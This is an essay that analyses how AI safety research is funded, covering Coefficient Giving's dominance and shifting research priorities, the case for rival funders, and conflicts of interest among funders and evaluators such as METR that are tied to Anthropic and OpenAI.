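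The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute launched in 2025 with about £15 million, is the nearest equivalent in AI safety. Its backers include governments, foundations and companies, among them Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Because a government body runs it, a researcher can benefit from a company's money without pleasing that company. But the project is probably smaller than the budgets of the companies' own safety teams. It also covers alignment but not the everyday harms of released products, and companies can stop contributing.

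The institute's record on air pollution may also be hard to repeat. Scientists can measure a city's air without a car maker's permission. A researcher with a grant from the Alignment Project can work on theory or on models that anyone can download, but may still need a company's permission to study its newest model or its users, and pooled funding can't replace that permission.

Pooled access to AI companies' data might limit their influence over who can do safety research. Strauss and colleagues propose that verified academics receive limited samples of data on how people use AI products, that accredited auditors see more under confidentiality agreements, and that regulators have the power to demand the rest. Companies and researchers would get some legal protection in return. The European Union's Digital Services Act lays the groundwork for researchers to obtain data from online platforms,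 though Bak-Coleman and colleagues think it is too early to know how well it works. Bak-Coleman and colleagues also propose that an independent board, free of competing interests, decide who gets access. Otherwise, a company could fund research through a pool it does not control and still choose which researchers get the data they need.

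## Foundations and the alignment agendas they support

Alignment researchers who don't need a company's permission for their work still need salaries and computing power, and Coefficient Giving pays for more of both than any other foundation. It has captured alignment research only if researchers could not easily replace its money, it ignores the evidence when choosing what to fund, and nobody else can correct its mistakes.

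### Who would replace the money

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had become a major donor to AI safety, went bankrupt in November 2022, and its grants stopped. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* puts the loss at roughly $32 million a year. This estimate is uncertain because FTX's main grant programme was less than a year old and never had a settled annual budget. But even half that amount would have been a serious loss to a field in which Coefficient Giving spent $46 million in 2023. The collapse left researchers more reliant on Coefficient Giving and showed that a second funder offers little security if its wealth depends on one company.

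A funder can also leave a field that it can still afford to support. In June 2024 Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient Giving's grants, announced that it would leave a handful of areas. *An update from Good Ventures* says these made up less than 5 percent of the foundation's annual grantmaking and adds that it would not expand into new causes by default. One was digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. Moskovitz explained that unusual causes use up limited capacity and create difficulties for the wider movement as well as for him and Tuna. He worried that research on digital minds would lead people to think that fears about AI depend on machines becoming conscious, as in the *Terminator* films. He was happy for other donors to pay for the work and share the burden of defending it.

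Other donors replaced only some of the money. Rethink Priorities, a research group that had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its work on animals, reported in *Has your organisation lost funding* that another foundation had promised to sustain its insect research through 2026. Its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It had raised some money for its work on digital minds but had no long-term commitments.

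None of these areas is an alignment agenda. The closest case is agent foundations, which missed out on funding for a different reason. According to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities*, Coefficient Giving had decided by late 2024 that most agent foundations work fell below its funding bar. A researcher is equally short of money whether the donor finds the topic awkward or the grantmaker thinks it poor value, but better results could overturn only the grantmaker's judgement. The donor's reasons can change too. In October 2025 Good Ventures became willing to consider digital minds again, along with more right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case.

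That same month, in its appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving told prospective donors that it could usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the last ones Good Ventures was making in AI safety. This was a sales pitch, but if the estimate is accurate, Good Ventures' preferences leave more cost-effective grants unfunded. In a field with many other donors, someone would already have funded the best of those grants, and the difference would have shrunk.

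In 2026, critics compared Coefficient Giving to a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market. They proposed a good test of concentration, which is whether anyone else could become a group's main funder if the current one withdrew. A theorist who needs one salary could probably find another funder, but it is hard to think who would replace Coefficient Giving at Resolution, a new nonprofit that received $160 million in 2026 and will initially have no other funder.

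Coefficient Giving resembles a monopsonist in that its grantees lack an alternative, but a textbook monopsonist uses its position to pay less, whereas Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries. The critics describe organisations whose staff ask in strategy meetings what Coefficient Giving will think of a plan. This evidence is anecdotal, and some of the critics advise donors or run funds that would gain if donors spread their money around. But we would expect a group with one possible funder to behave this way, and Coefficient Giving's own grantees have asked for other sources of money.

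Many alignment researchers could also leave for jobs at AI companies, but they would have to work on what the company wanted. The large alignment nonprofits plainly depend on Coefficient Giving, and so do the agendas that only these nonprofits pursue.

### From benchmarks to theory in two years

Coefficient Giving's technical grants have changed a lot since 2024. A count of its public grants database late that year found about $28 million for technical AI safety, 68 percent of it for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do. Its other technical grants had fallen by about 80 percent since 2022. Critics worried that the field would learn to tell when AI became dangerous but not how to make it safe.

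The funder's staff replied that the database was missing some grants and that the year had two months left. They also argued, plausibly, that evidence of dangerous abilities could persuade people to put safeguards in place. More importantly, most of the evaluation grants came from a single request for proposals, so the year's percentages may be weak evidence of what the funder thinks the field needs.

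Staff shortages probably explain much of this. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there, wrote that a lack of grantmakers had held the work back, and that people with the technical background had been hard to hire. He added that when staff looked for what they were missing, they found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2025) came next and was much broader, offering roughly $40 million over five months for research in 21 areas. Coefficient Giving marked some areas as favourites and warned that proposals in others would face a high bar.

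| Group of research areas | Areas | Favourites | High bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking safeguards and repairing them | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Deception and other sophisticated misbehaviour | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Making models more transparent | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Theories that predict how models will behave | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Conceptual work and new approaches to superintelligence | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 21 | 8 | 3 |

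Some of these preferences clearly reflect evidence rather than the funder's wish to protect research it had already backed. The funder noted in its request that interpretability had found few practical uses and had rarely beaten methods that ignore a model's inner workings, so it favoured research that applied interpretability to realistic tasks. It also wanted researchers who were trying to find the concepts inside a model to look beyond sparse autoencoders, the most widely studied tool. It wrote that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs designed to make it misbehave, had failed to produce reliably safe systems, and it made alternatives to it one of its favourite topics.

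Other preferences are harder to defend. Coefficient Giving admitted that the list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew, and said that it was not a list of the most important directions. It also argued that many current safety methods may break down once AI far exceeds human ability, and that fixing this seems to need fundamental research. Yet it set a high bar for new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and encouraged applicants to work on something else if they could. It may have done so because grand new theories are easy to propose and hard to assess, but the request did not give that reason. Evaluators who mostly know experimental work will also find experiments easier to approve.

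The request came with a guide in which Open Philanthropy, as the funder was then called, described about a hundred example projects and asked readers to criticize its priorities. The guide gives newcomers a useful overview of the field, but the organisation that wrote it will also judge their applications.

Evaluations remained in the funder's portfolio in 2025 because it opened a separate request for work on them. The new request therefore expanded the portfolio.

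Grants to Redwood Research show how far the budget for one agenda can grow. An early grant from Open Philanthropy gave Redwood $10.7 million over 18 months, or about $7 million a year. In November 2025, Redwood received $36.6 million. By September 2026, Coefficient Giving was reporting that its grantmakers had recommended more than $70 million over the next two years, about five times the early annual rate. One reason it has given for its confidence in control research is that Britain's AI Security Institute now does it too. That is better evidence than a citation count, but an institute may adopt a method because it is the best one available, so adoption does not show whether the safeguards would hold against a model much more capable than today's.

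The grant to Resolution came in July 2026, and Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution brings together researchers from the AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies a branch of pure mathematics to how neural networks learn. Its founders object that AI companies mostly react to problems as they appear, and that even when the companies' methods work, nobody knows when they will stop working. The founders want theoretical reasons for expecting a model that behaves well in tests to behave well elsewhere, and they plan to use AI heavily to find these reasons.

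Coefficient Giving had discouraged new theories of superintelligence, yet it gave Resolution, a theory-led group, four times the budget of the entire 2025 request. The amount of funding changed more than the funder's research preferences, since much of Resolution's agenda was already on the 2025 list. The agenda includes debate, in which two AI systems argue and a human judges, and methods for estimating the chance of rare but disastrous behaviour. Both fell within favoured areas in 2025. Resolution is also interested in agent foundations, which Coefficient Giving had mostly turned down.

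Project Tailwind, the call for founders, followed in September 2026. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* says that the AI field is only starting to build institutions like aviation's incident investigators and medicine's trial regulators. The project pays a bounty for referring a successful founder. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million and says that founders may pitch ideas that are not on the project's own list. In that respect Tailwind is less restrictive than the 2025 request, though its staff will filter out anything not directly related to catastrophic risk.

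### Is the funder learning, or is the field following the money?

The turn to theory in 2026 could be a response to evidence. Resolution's founders point out that AI models have recently made real progress in mathematics, including on a famous Paul Erdős problem about distances between points. They also think proofs help filter out AI-generated research that only looks like progress. If AI can now do some of the mathematics, theory has become cheaper and a sensible funder would support more of it. Coefficient Giving made a similar bet when it gave an initial $10 million to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman for an institute that would draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation.

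But its budget also grew enormously over the same period, so it could afford to fund theory without valuing it more highly. None of its announcements names an alignment agenda that it cut because of disappointing results. The 2025 request comes closest, by criticizing particular methods. A funder with a rising budget can keep adding agendas without revealing how it reacts to failure.

Resolution's founders did not take up theory to win this grant. Timaeus was applying its mathematics to alignment before Resolution existed, and its head of research had left a tenured post to develop the approach. But the founders also say that one large group lets donors give more to a single recipient, and they initially set out to raise $100 million to $150 million. The money may therefore have influenced how these researchers organised themselves more than what they believed.

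Data on what funded and rejected applicants do later would settle some of these questions. Suppose that 40 equally good theorists apply to a funder that can pay for 20. Two years later, 15 of the funded theorists still work on theory, but only 5 of the rejected ones do. The grants therefore kept roughly 10 theorists working on theory. The five funded theorists who left must have had a reason other than a lack of funding. If most of those who left took up one of the funder's favourite topics, they may have been thinking about the next grant, but probably not if they moved to a topic it disliked. This comparison requires lists of rejected applicants, which only funders have.

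Outsiders could make a rougher comparison with academics funded by government grants. If those academics moved from interpretability to control at the same time as Coefficient Giving's grantees, new results would better explain the shift than the funder's preferences would. When Coefficient Giving makes a large grant, it could also say what result would lead it to stop funding the work. Resolution's grant has conditions on $52 million of the total, but they concern hiring and computing needs, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

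### Researchers also drift on their own

An alternative explanation for the field's narrowness is that researchers prefer problems they can make progress on, regardless of funders' influence. An experiment on a current model may produce a paper in a few months, while someone working on a theory of superintelligence may have nothing to show for years and no clear way of knowing whether the theory is right. A young researcher who needs a job or just enjoys getting results will often choose the experiment.

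Resolution's founders think that safety research at AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. Pressure from the companies could explain this, so on its own it would be weak evidence of a drift away from theory. But the founders fear that urgent work will also draw researchers away at their own organisation, which has money set aside for theory. They plan to resist this by giving each research director a lot of freedom over topics and hiring. Their fear is a prediction, not an observation, but they expect to be tempted away from theory despite having strong reasons to stick with it.

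Drift can make a neutral funder look biased. If 80 of every 100 proposals are experimental and 20 are theoretical, a funder that approves a tenth of each kind will support eight experimental projects and two theoretical ones. A critic who saw only the grants might conclude that the funder is biased against theory. Favaloro's remark about the shortage of excellent proposals suggests that a similar effect could have occurred in technical safety generally.

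Drift does not excuse a dominant funder, which is in the best position to pay for the unpopular approaches that a field needs. Coefficient Giving went along with the drift in 2025, when it set a high bar for conceptual work, but pushed against it in 2026 by funding Resolution. Overall, its record suggests that it responds to evidence, though sometimes late and not always for reasons it has published.

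### Rival funders and scarce expertise

If Coefficient Giving is wrong about an agenda, another funder needs to be able to support it. Coefficient Giving's defenders can point to several funders with different views. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets outsiders choose its grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists twelve evaluators across three tracks, including one devoted to fairness and another to freedom. Another grantmaker, in *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, argues that unaligned superintelligence is the default outcome at the current level of alignment theory. This grantmaker wants to fund technical research ambitious enough that it might apply to strongly superintelligent systems, and so might support a theorist whom Coefficient Giving had rejected.

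This kind of correction has already worked once. When Coefficient Giving was slow to fund technical safety, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already supporting some of it, and Coefficient Giving later said it was glad of that. But the *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the smaller fund's grants at about $10 million in 2025, which was enough to keep some projects going but not to make up for the larger funder's mistake.

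The funders are also less separate than they appear. Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety and offers to introduce them to the Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview. Moskovitz is expected to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new multi-donor platform, according to *Lightcone Commons*. Donors who take the same advice will tend to overlook the same things.

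Another defence of concentrated funding is that few people know how to make AI safety grants. Hazell (2026) estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that there were perhaps 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world. Coefficient Giving has made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and has private information about their results. New foundations might hire away its staff or make worse grants while they learn.

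The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, challenged this in the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. The fund's temporary evaluators spend a month or two directing millions of dollars. He argued that if they do it well, grantmaking can't be so hard and Coefficient Giving could do the same, and that if they do it badly, the fund should stop using them. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that temporary evaluators mostly choose among applications, whereas his staff were increasingly headhunting founders, which takes much longer. He also said that he sometimes knew something specific about a group that made him doubtful.

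Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker, and asked why that was not enough. Someone from Coefficient Giving answered that the people who matter are those who could join the field if funded. This is a fair point about growth, but it doesn't explain why the people who choose the grants should work in one organisation. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient Giving employs about 70 of the roughly 109 AI safety staff at the eleven listed funders.

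Expertise also counts for less where nobody can measure success. A malaria grantmaker can see whether fewer children fell ill, but Coefficient Giving warns Tailwind's applicants that avoiding a catastrophe is nearly impossible to measure. Its staff can learn which groups hire well, finish their projects and produce work that others use, but not yet which agendas would align a superintelligence. On that subject, ten years of grantmaking may not give them much advantage over a well-read outsider.

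Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and announced Lightcone Commons, goes further. In a 2026 conversation with Austin Chen, the founder of the funding platform Manifund, he argued that professional grantmakers suffer from not doing the work themselves. He thinks Coefficient Giving used to make up for this because many of its staff published their own research and ideas, but that they have now completely stopped. That overstates the change, since the organisation published a three-part series on its approach to AI in 2025. But a strategy post doesn't replace detailed arguments from grantmakers that outsiders can challenge. Habryka has a stake in the dispute because he is building a rival system.

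The rejected agendas may simply be weak. Most new ideas in any science fail, and a rejection from Coefficient Giving is not a sign of hidden merit. Its staff may well be right about most agent foundations research, but we would have better reason to think so if several funders with different views had examined the work and reached the same conclusion. If only one funder has looked closely, it is hard to tell whether an agenda is weak or has been overlooked.

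Having more funders would also create a risk that philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides what happens. A project that most funders consider dangerous will still be funded if one of them misjudges it. The table shows how the chance that a project is funded changes with the number of funders, assuming that they judge independently and that each has a 50 percent chance of backing a good but unusual project and a 5 percent chance of backing a harmful one.

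| Number of funders | Chance that someone backs the good project | Chance that someone backs the harmful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |

Going from one funder to three adds 38 points to the good project's chances and 9 to the harmful one's. Going from three to ten adds only 12 points to the good project's chances and 26 to the harmful one's. The exact numbers are invented, and a single dangerous grant could do more damage than many good ones could undo. But the pattern supports the more careful critics' call for a handful of large funders rather than a hundred. Those funders could lower the risk further by warning one another about specific dangers while keeping their opinions about promising agendas to themselves.

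The field can therefore correct Coefficient Giving, but more easily on some agendas than on others. A small theoretical project has several possible funders. An agenda that needs a team of 50 and a large computing budget has few, and Coefficient Giving could end it by losing interest. Such an agenda depends on a funder that the field can only weakly correct, and this dependence would become capture if the funder also stopped responding to evidence.

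### Long grants, published refusals and second funders

A long, unrestricted grant protects a researcher who has bad news. Redwood's early $10.7 million was for general support, so the funder did not tie it to a particular project. Redwood had worked on adversarial training and interpretability before it developed control, and a group with general support can change direction like this without asking permission. Resolution says it will look for evidence that alignment is hard as well as for solutions. A funder that wants to hear such evidence should make sure that staff don't lose their jobs for reporting it. It could promise another year of funding whatever the results, which would give the group time to find another funder.

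One drawback of long grants is that a funder that has committed its money for ten years can't move it when an agenda fails. This matters less to people who expect transformative AI within a few years. Coefficient Giving recently renewed its support for Epoch AI for three years, which would cover most of the time that matters on the shortest forecasts. The larger weakness is that long grants do nothing for agendas the funder has never supported.

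Publishing reasons for rejection would help researchers decide whether to improve their work, wait, or look for another donor. Applicants to the 2025 request could expect a reply to a 300-word summary within two weeks, but Tailwind does not promise to answer every submission. Explaining each rejection in public would take staff time, embarrass applicants and sometimes reveal confidential information. Coefficient Giving could avoid most of these problems by publishing its reasons for rejection by research agenda instead. Once a year, it could report how many proposals on agent foundations it had turned down, and how many of those failed because of quality, lack of staff time or a donor's objection. It could also state what result would change its mind.

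Some critics want funders to go further and score every application against written criteria, as many traditional foundations do. Written criteria would make it harder for a grantmaker to favour a friend's project without noticing. They would work better for choosing between similar proposals than between research agendas, because nobody knows how to score a theory of superintelligence. Applicants would also learn to write whatever scores well. Even so, a funder that wrote down its criteria and let grantmakers overrule them if they explained why would leave a record that others could check.

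An independent second funder does the most to correct the first funder's mistakes, because it can act when it disagrees. Lightcone Commons is an attempt to make this easier. Habryka explains that each evaluator ranks the applicants in the order they would fund them. A donor can then see which grants another million dollars would pay for before deciding whether to give it. *Introducing Lightcone Commons* says that anyone giving away at least $100,000 this year may take part, and that donors can bring their own evaluators. Small donors could therefore support an unpopular agenda together without each setting up a foundation.

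Habryka built the same method for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but he complains that the fund's managers limit what the evaluators may support, and that in 2026 they suddenly blocked early grants to advocacy groups. About 25 organisations had been counting on the money. The case shows that a good procedure does not guarantee independence, because the donors and managers behind a panel still decide how much influence its members' disagreement has.

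A second funder also has to avoid copying the first. One commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund why it had underfunded particular groups. This would be useful if the reason was a full queue or a recent large grant. But if Coefficient Giving also shared its opinion of each agenda, the smaller fund might defer to it, and researchers would then get the same judgement from both funders.

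Britain's Alignment Project has money that Good Ventures does not control. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the fund's total has reached £27 million, with 60 projects in the first group of grants. That total is perhaps a quarter of what Coefficient Giving gave to Resolution alone. Several members of the institute's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, have left to found Resolution. They may do more good there, but a second funder needs people as well as money, and the dominant funder can afford to pay them more.

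## Funders and evaluators with a stake in AI companies

Coefficient Giving's critics mostly object to its opinions, such as its doubts about agent foundations. Some also object that people who fund it have a financial interest in Anthropic. The two objections differ because a grantmaker can easily drop a mistaken opinion when the evidence changes, whereas an Anthropic shareholder who accepted evidence that the company's models were dangerous could still lose money because of it.

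A funder's financial interest matters more for some grants than for others. Mathematical research on goal-directed systems will barely affect a company's share price, but a report that a new model is unsafe to release might. A funder with shares in Anthropic might also gain from a damning report on OpenAI, and an investor who plans to hold shares for decades may want early warning of a fault that could ruin the company. We therefore can't infer from a funder's stake alone which way the funder will lean on a particular question.

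### What is known about the Anthropic stake

Moskovitz and Tuna moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle to reinvest its returns, according to the Fortune article *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). The article does not name the vehicle or give a date for the valuation.

Their foundation, Good Ventures, is the obvious candidate, but its tax data neither confirm this nor rule it out. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* gives total assets of $7.94 billion in June 2024 but does not list investments. The balance sheet in Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 shows $2.4 billion in corporate stock and $2.3 billion in other investments, without naming a company in either line. Both sets of figures may predate the transfer.

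The stake's present value is also uncertain. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $1.5 trillion at its listing. Assuming nobody has sold any of it, a stake worth $500 million at the March price would be worth about $12 billion at the listing price, and one worth $500 million at the September price would be worth about $4 billion. Both figures are too high because Anthropic has since issued new shares. A social media post by kevinnbass (2026) says that Good Ventures Foundation owns the stake and that it is worth more than $7.7 billion. That amount falls between the two estimates, but the estimates are too far apart to confirm it. Even $4 billion would be about half of the foundation's total assets in June 2024.

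Because the shares are in a nonprofit vehicle, Moskovitz and Tuna presumably cannot spend the gains on themselves, but the causes they support still benefit when the price rises. A foundation that intends to fund AI safety research with Anthropic shares has a charitable reason to want Anthropic to do well, and people may be less suspicious of a charitable reason than of a selfish one.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, recorded in October 2025, Moskovitz said that he was a board observer at Anthropic, a role that usually lets an investor attend meetings without voting. He described an unresolved tension about whether safety research also makes AI more capable, but not one about whether his shares might affect his grants. He also said that he stopped running his software company, Asana, partly because he used to disagree with Open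 Philanthropy's programme officers without having time to argue his side. The main donor was therefore becoming more involved in AI grants while he was an observer on Anthropic's board.

Good Ventures Foundation's 2024 filing lists Divesh Makan as a director. Goldman Sachs carries a press release in which Divesh Makan, a partner at the investment firm ICONIQ, celebrates leading a funding round for Anthropic. The name is unusual enough that this is very probably the same man. If so, he would have a professional interest in Anthropic's success, separate from whatever the foundation owns.

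Moving to another funder might not solve the problem. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it named Jaan Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt among the others. The announcement doesn't show whether they still hold the shares, but an evaluator that wanted to avoid money from anyone who had ever invested in Anthropic would have to rule out Schmidt Sciences and the Tallinn-funded Survival and Flourishing Fund as well as Good Ventures.

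### From funder to company, and back

Staff also move between funders and the companies. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. Fortune (2025) reported that he had since joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. Open Philanthropy was also linked to OpenAI through Moskovitz and Tuna's giving, which included $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2017.

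Joe Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy for almost seven years and led the team that investigated its main beliefs about AI. At the end of October 2025 he left to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he recalls that an early aim of the team was to let a thoughtful person who did not trust the staff follow their reasoning and either come to agree or point out where it went wrong. He thought this mattered for the health of the organisation's own thinking, even though few readers would do it.

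That is a useful standard for judging moves like Carlsmith's. Joining an AI company may change someone's judgement in ways they can't detect, so their saying that it hasn't is weak evidence either way. Outsiders can check the reasoning if they have access to it. Carlsmith wrote for the public at Open Philanthropy, but much of the reasoning inside an AI company is confidential. He showed his farewell post to communications staff at both organisations before publishing it, and said that he spoke only for himself.

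Evaluators, the outside organisations that assess a company's models or safety claims, recruit from the same small group of people. The staff page of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, lists Ajeya Cotra, whose forecasts Carlsmith counts among his old team's achievements, and Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI after complaining about its economic research. Jacob Trefethen went from Coefficient Giving to the OpenAI Foundation, according to Smith.

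These moves affect independence differently. Cunningham knows how OpenAI handles unwelcome findings, and his complaint suggests that he is unlikely to go easy on it. A former employee who still owns shares in a company is in a weaker position to judge it, but can sell the shares. The hardest case is a grantmaker or evaluator who might want to work at Anthropic next year, because that person has a reason to avoid offending it now and no record of past employers would reveal this.

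### Why a verdict needs more independence than an experiment

Exploratory research usually needs no safeguard against a funder's bias beyond telling readers who paid for it. If five teams study whether interpretability can detect deception, and one team's sponsor badly wants the answer to be yes, the other four can repeat that team's experiments and publish their results if they differ. Enthusiasm may even help at this stage, because someone has to believe in an unpromising method long enough to test it properly.

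When a company has an unreleased model assessed, it shows confidential material to a few evaluators and must decide fairly soon whether to release the model. If the evaluators are wrong, no rival team has the evidence to correct them, and the mistake may come to light only after millions of people are using the model. Their report is also more likely than an academic paper to affect the company's sales or share price.

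Using several evaluators could supply some of the missing correction. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September, asks companies to give access to several organisations and let them explain where they disagree with one another and with the company's staff. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Having several evaluators also helps little unless they examine the same risks, since otherwise each risk still gets only one verdict.

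OpenAI chose METR and Redwood Research to investigate its July 2026 incident. Redwood depends on a large grant from Coefficient Giving, whose main donor had a stake in OpenAI's chief rival. TNW reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's staff page now lists Greenblatt as well, which makes the two organisations look less like separate sources of opinion.

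The investigators had financial incentives both to be gentle with OpenAI, so that it would invite them back, and to be harsh, to please a donor with Anthropic shares. There is no evidence that either incentive affected the report, and if both did, their effects would not reliably cancel out. Still, in most industries a company would object if a rival's shareholder had funded its investigators. OpenAI may have accepted the arrangement because hardly anyone else could do the work.

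### Is the independence manufactured?

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that such evaluators are not independent in any sense the public should accept. He criticises the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations founded and chaired by the nonprofit Transluce, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. He traces a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. One example is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Another is Page Hedley, who worked at OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy and now runs the evaluator Guidelight.

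Bak-Coleman asks how readers would feel if charities linked to BP and Shell paid for the groups that assessed those companies. He suggests that putting a charity between the money and the evaluator does not obviously remove the influence. He expects the reply that some donors have given their shares away and some former employees have sold theirs. He answers that the problem lies in the structure, not in anyone's intentions, and that public trust matters as well as actual influence.

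The Forum's letter defines "meaningfully independent". An AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any reward depend on the evaluator's findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce its conflicts of interest. More than 100 people signed at first, and Transluce later counted over 200. The letter's conditions apply to AI companies but do not mention their shareholders, so a charity holding billions of dollars of a company's stock could fund that company's evaluator without breaking the rule on ownership.

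*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the Forum's longer standard, AEF-1, which dates from December 2025. Bak-Coleman argues that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that it lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard requires an evaluator to disclose partial ownership by a competitor, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. He also thinks the standard can do nothing about an evaluator's fear of losing access next time. To show how the gaps combine, he describes a hypothetical man who gives his sister his shares in their AI company and founds an evaluator with money from their father, who is also an investor. The sister then offers him a much better-paid job while he is assessing her company.

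No real evaluator is known to have done anything like this, but the example shows why a checklist is not enough. METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, has a broader test. Staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the people concerned contributed to the assessment. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The man in the example would fail this test whichever rules he had obeyed. The weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine the outsider's reaction, and they may be too charitable to people they know. The test also covers the staff who work on an assessment, whereas Bak-Coleman is at least as worried about donors.

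METR's funding has fewer conflicts of interest than the general pattern he describes would suggest. METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, and the donors it names do not include Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures. It also refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading AI companies. This is stricter than its old rule, which its founder described in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*. That rule allowed such gifts if they came from people other than senior decision-makers and made up less than half of METR's funding.

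Some gaps remain. AI companies give METR a lot of model access that it would otherwise have to buy. METR lists Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as supporters, and its published rule on donations covers employees but not investors. It also takes money from pooled funds such as Longview's. If an Anthropic employee gave to such a fund without mentioning METR, and the fund's managers then chose METR, the employee would not have directed the donation. This route could become important as Anthropic's staff start giving away their shares.

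Bak-Coleman's account also treats weak and strong connections alike. Hedley spent time at OpenAI but still led *Not For Private Gain*, a 2025 open letter urging state attorneys general to block the company's restructuring. The oil comparison also gets the history wrong in one respect. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* notes that Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so these donors did not invent a concern about safety to protect their shares. But acquiring a financial interest in a sincere belief may still make it harder for people to change their minds.

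Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, denies that it is a charitable arm of Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he told Smith, adding that his organisation did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He is right about the past, since most of the $7 billion it has given away came from a Facebook fortune. But Smith also describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of two main vehicles for the new AI wealth. A foundation that hopes for large gifts from a company's employees has reason to care what happens to the company, even if it owns no shares. Berger will need better evidence for his denial once that money arrives.

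### METR's criticism of Anthropic

The best evidence against the charge of manufactured independence is that METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic. In November 2026, it said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. An evaluator that existed to reassure the public on Anthropic's behalf would have had little reason to publish this.

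METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible safety concern and also a commercial one, and outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed. METR was free to publish an unwelcome conclusion, so it does well on the freedom-to-publish test, but readers have to take much of the argument for that conclusion on trust. Nobody outside METR and Anthropic could have noticed if the redactions had removed contrary evidence.

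Criticism from an evaluator is strong evidence even for a reader who suspects the evaluator of favouring the company. Suppose a reader thinks a model is as likely to be dangerous as safe. An impartial evaluator would call the model safe 95 percent of the time if it is safe, and 20 percent of the time if it is dangerous. An evaluator that leans towards the company would call it safe 98 percent of the time if it is safe, and 60 percent of the time if it is dangerous.

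| The evaluator's report | Chance the model is dangerous, if the evaluator is impartial | Chance the model is dangerous, if it leans towards the company |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 17% | 38% |
| "Dangerous" | 94% | 95% |

The lean barely affects how readers should interpret bad news, but it more than doubles the danger that remains after good news. One critical report therefore makes it less likely that METR leans heavily towards Anthropic, without proving that its reassuring reports are reliable. METR has issued both critical and reassuring reports. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarised METR's view of one risk report, saying that METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk was low. Readers who are unsure about METR's independence have more reason to question its agreement that the risk was low than its doubts about the method.

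The same reasoning applies in reverse to an evaluator with a reason to be harsh. If a donor with Anthropic shares paid for an assessment of OpenAI, readers should be more cautious about a finding that OpenAI was dangerous than about one that it was safe.

### When the money depends on share prices

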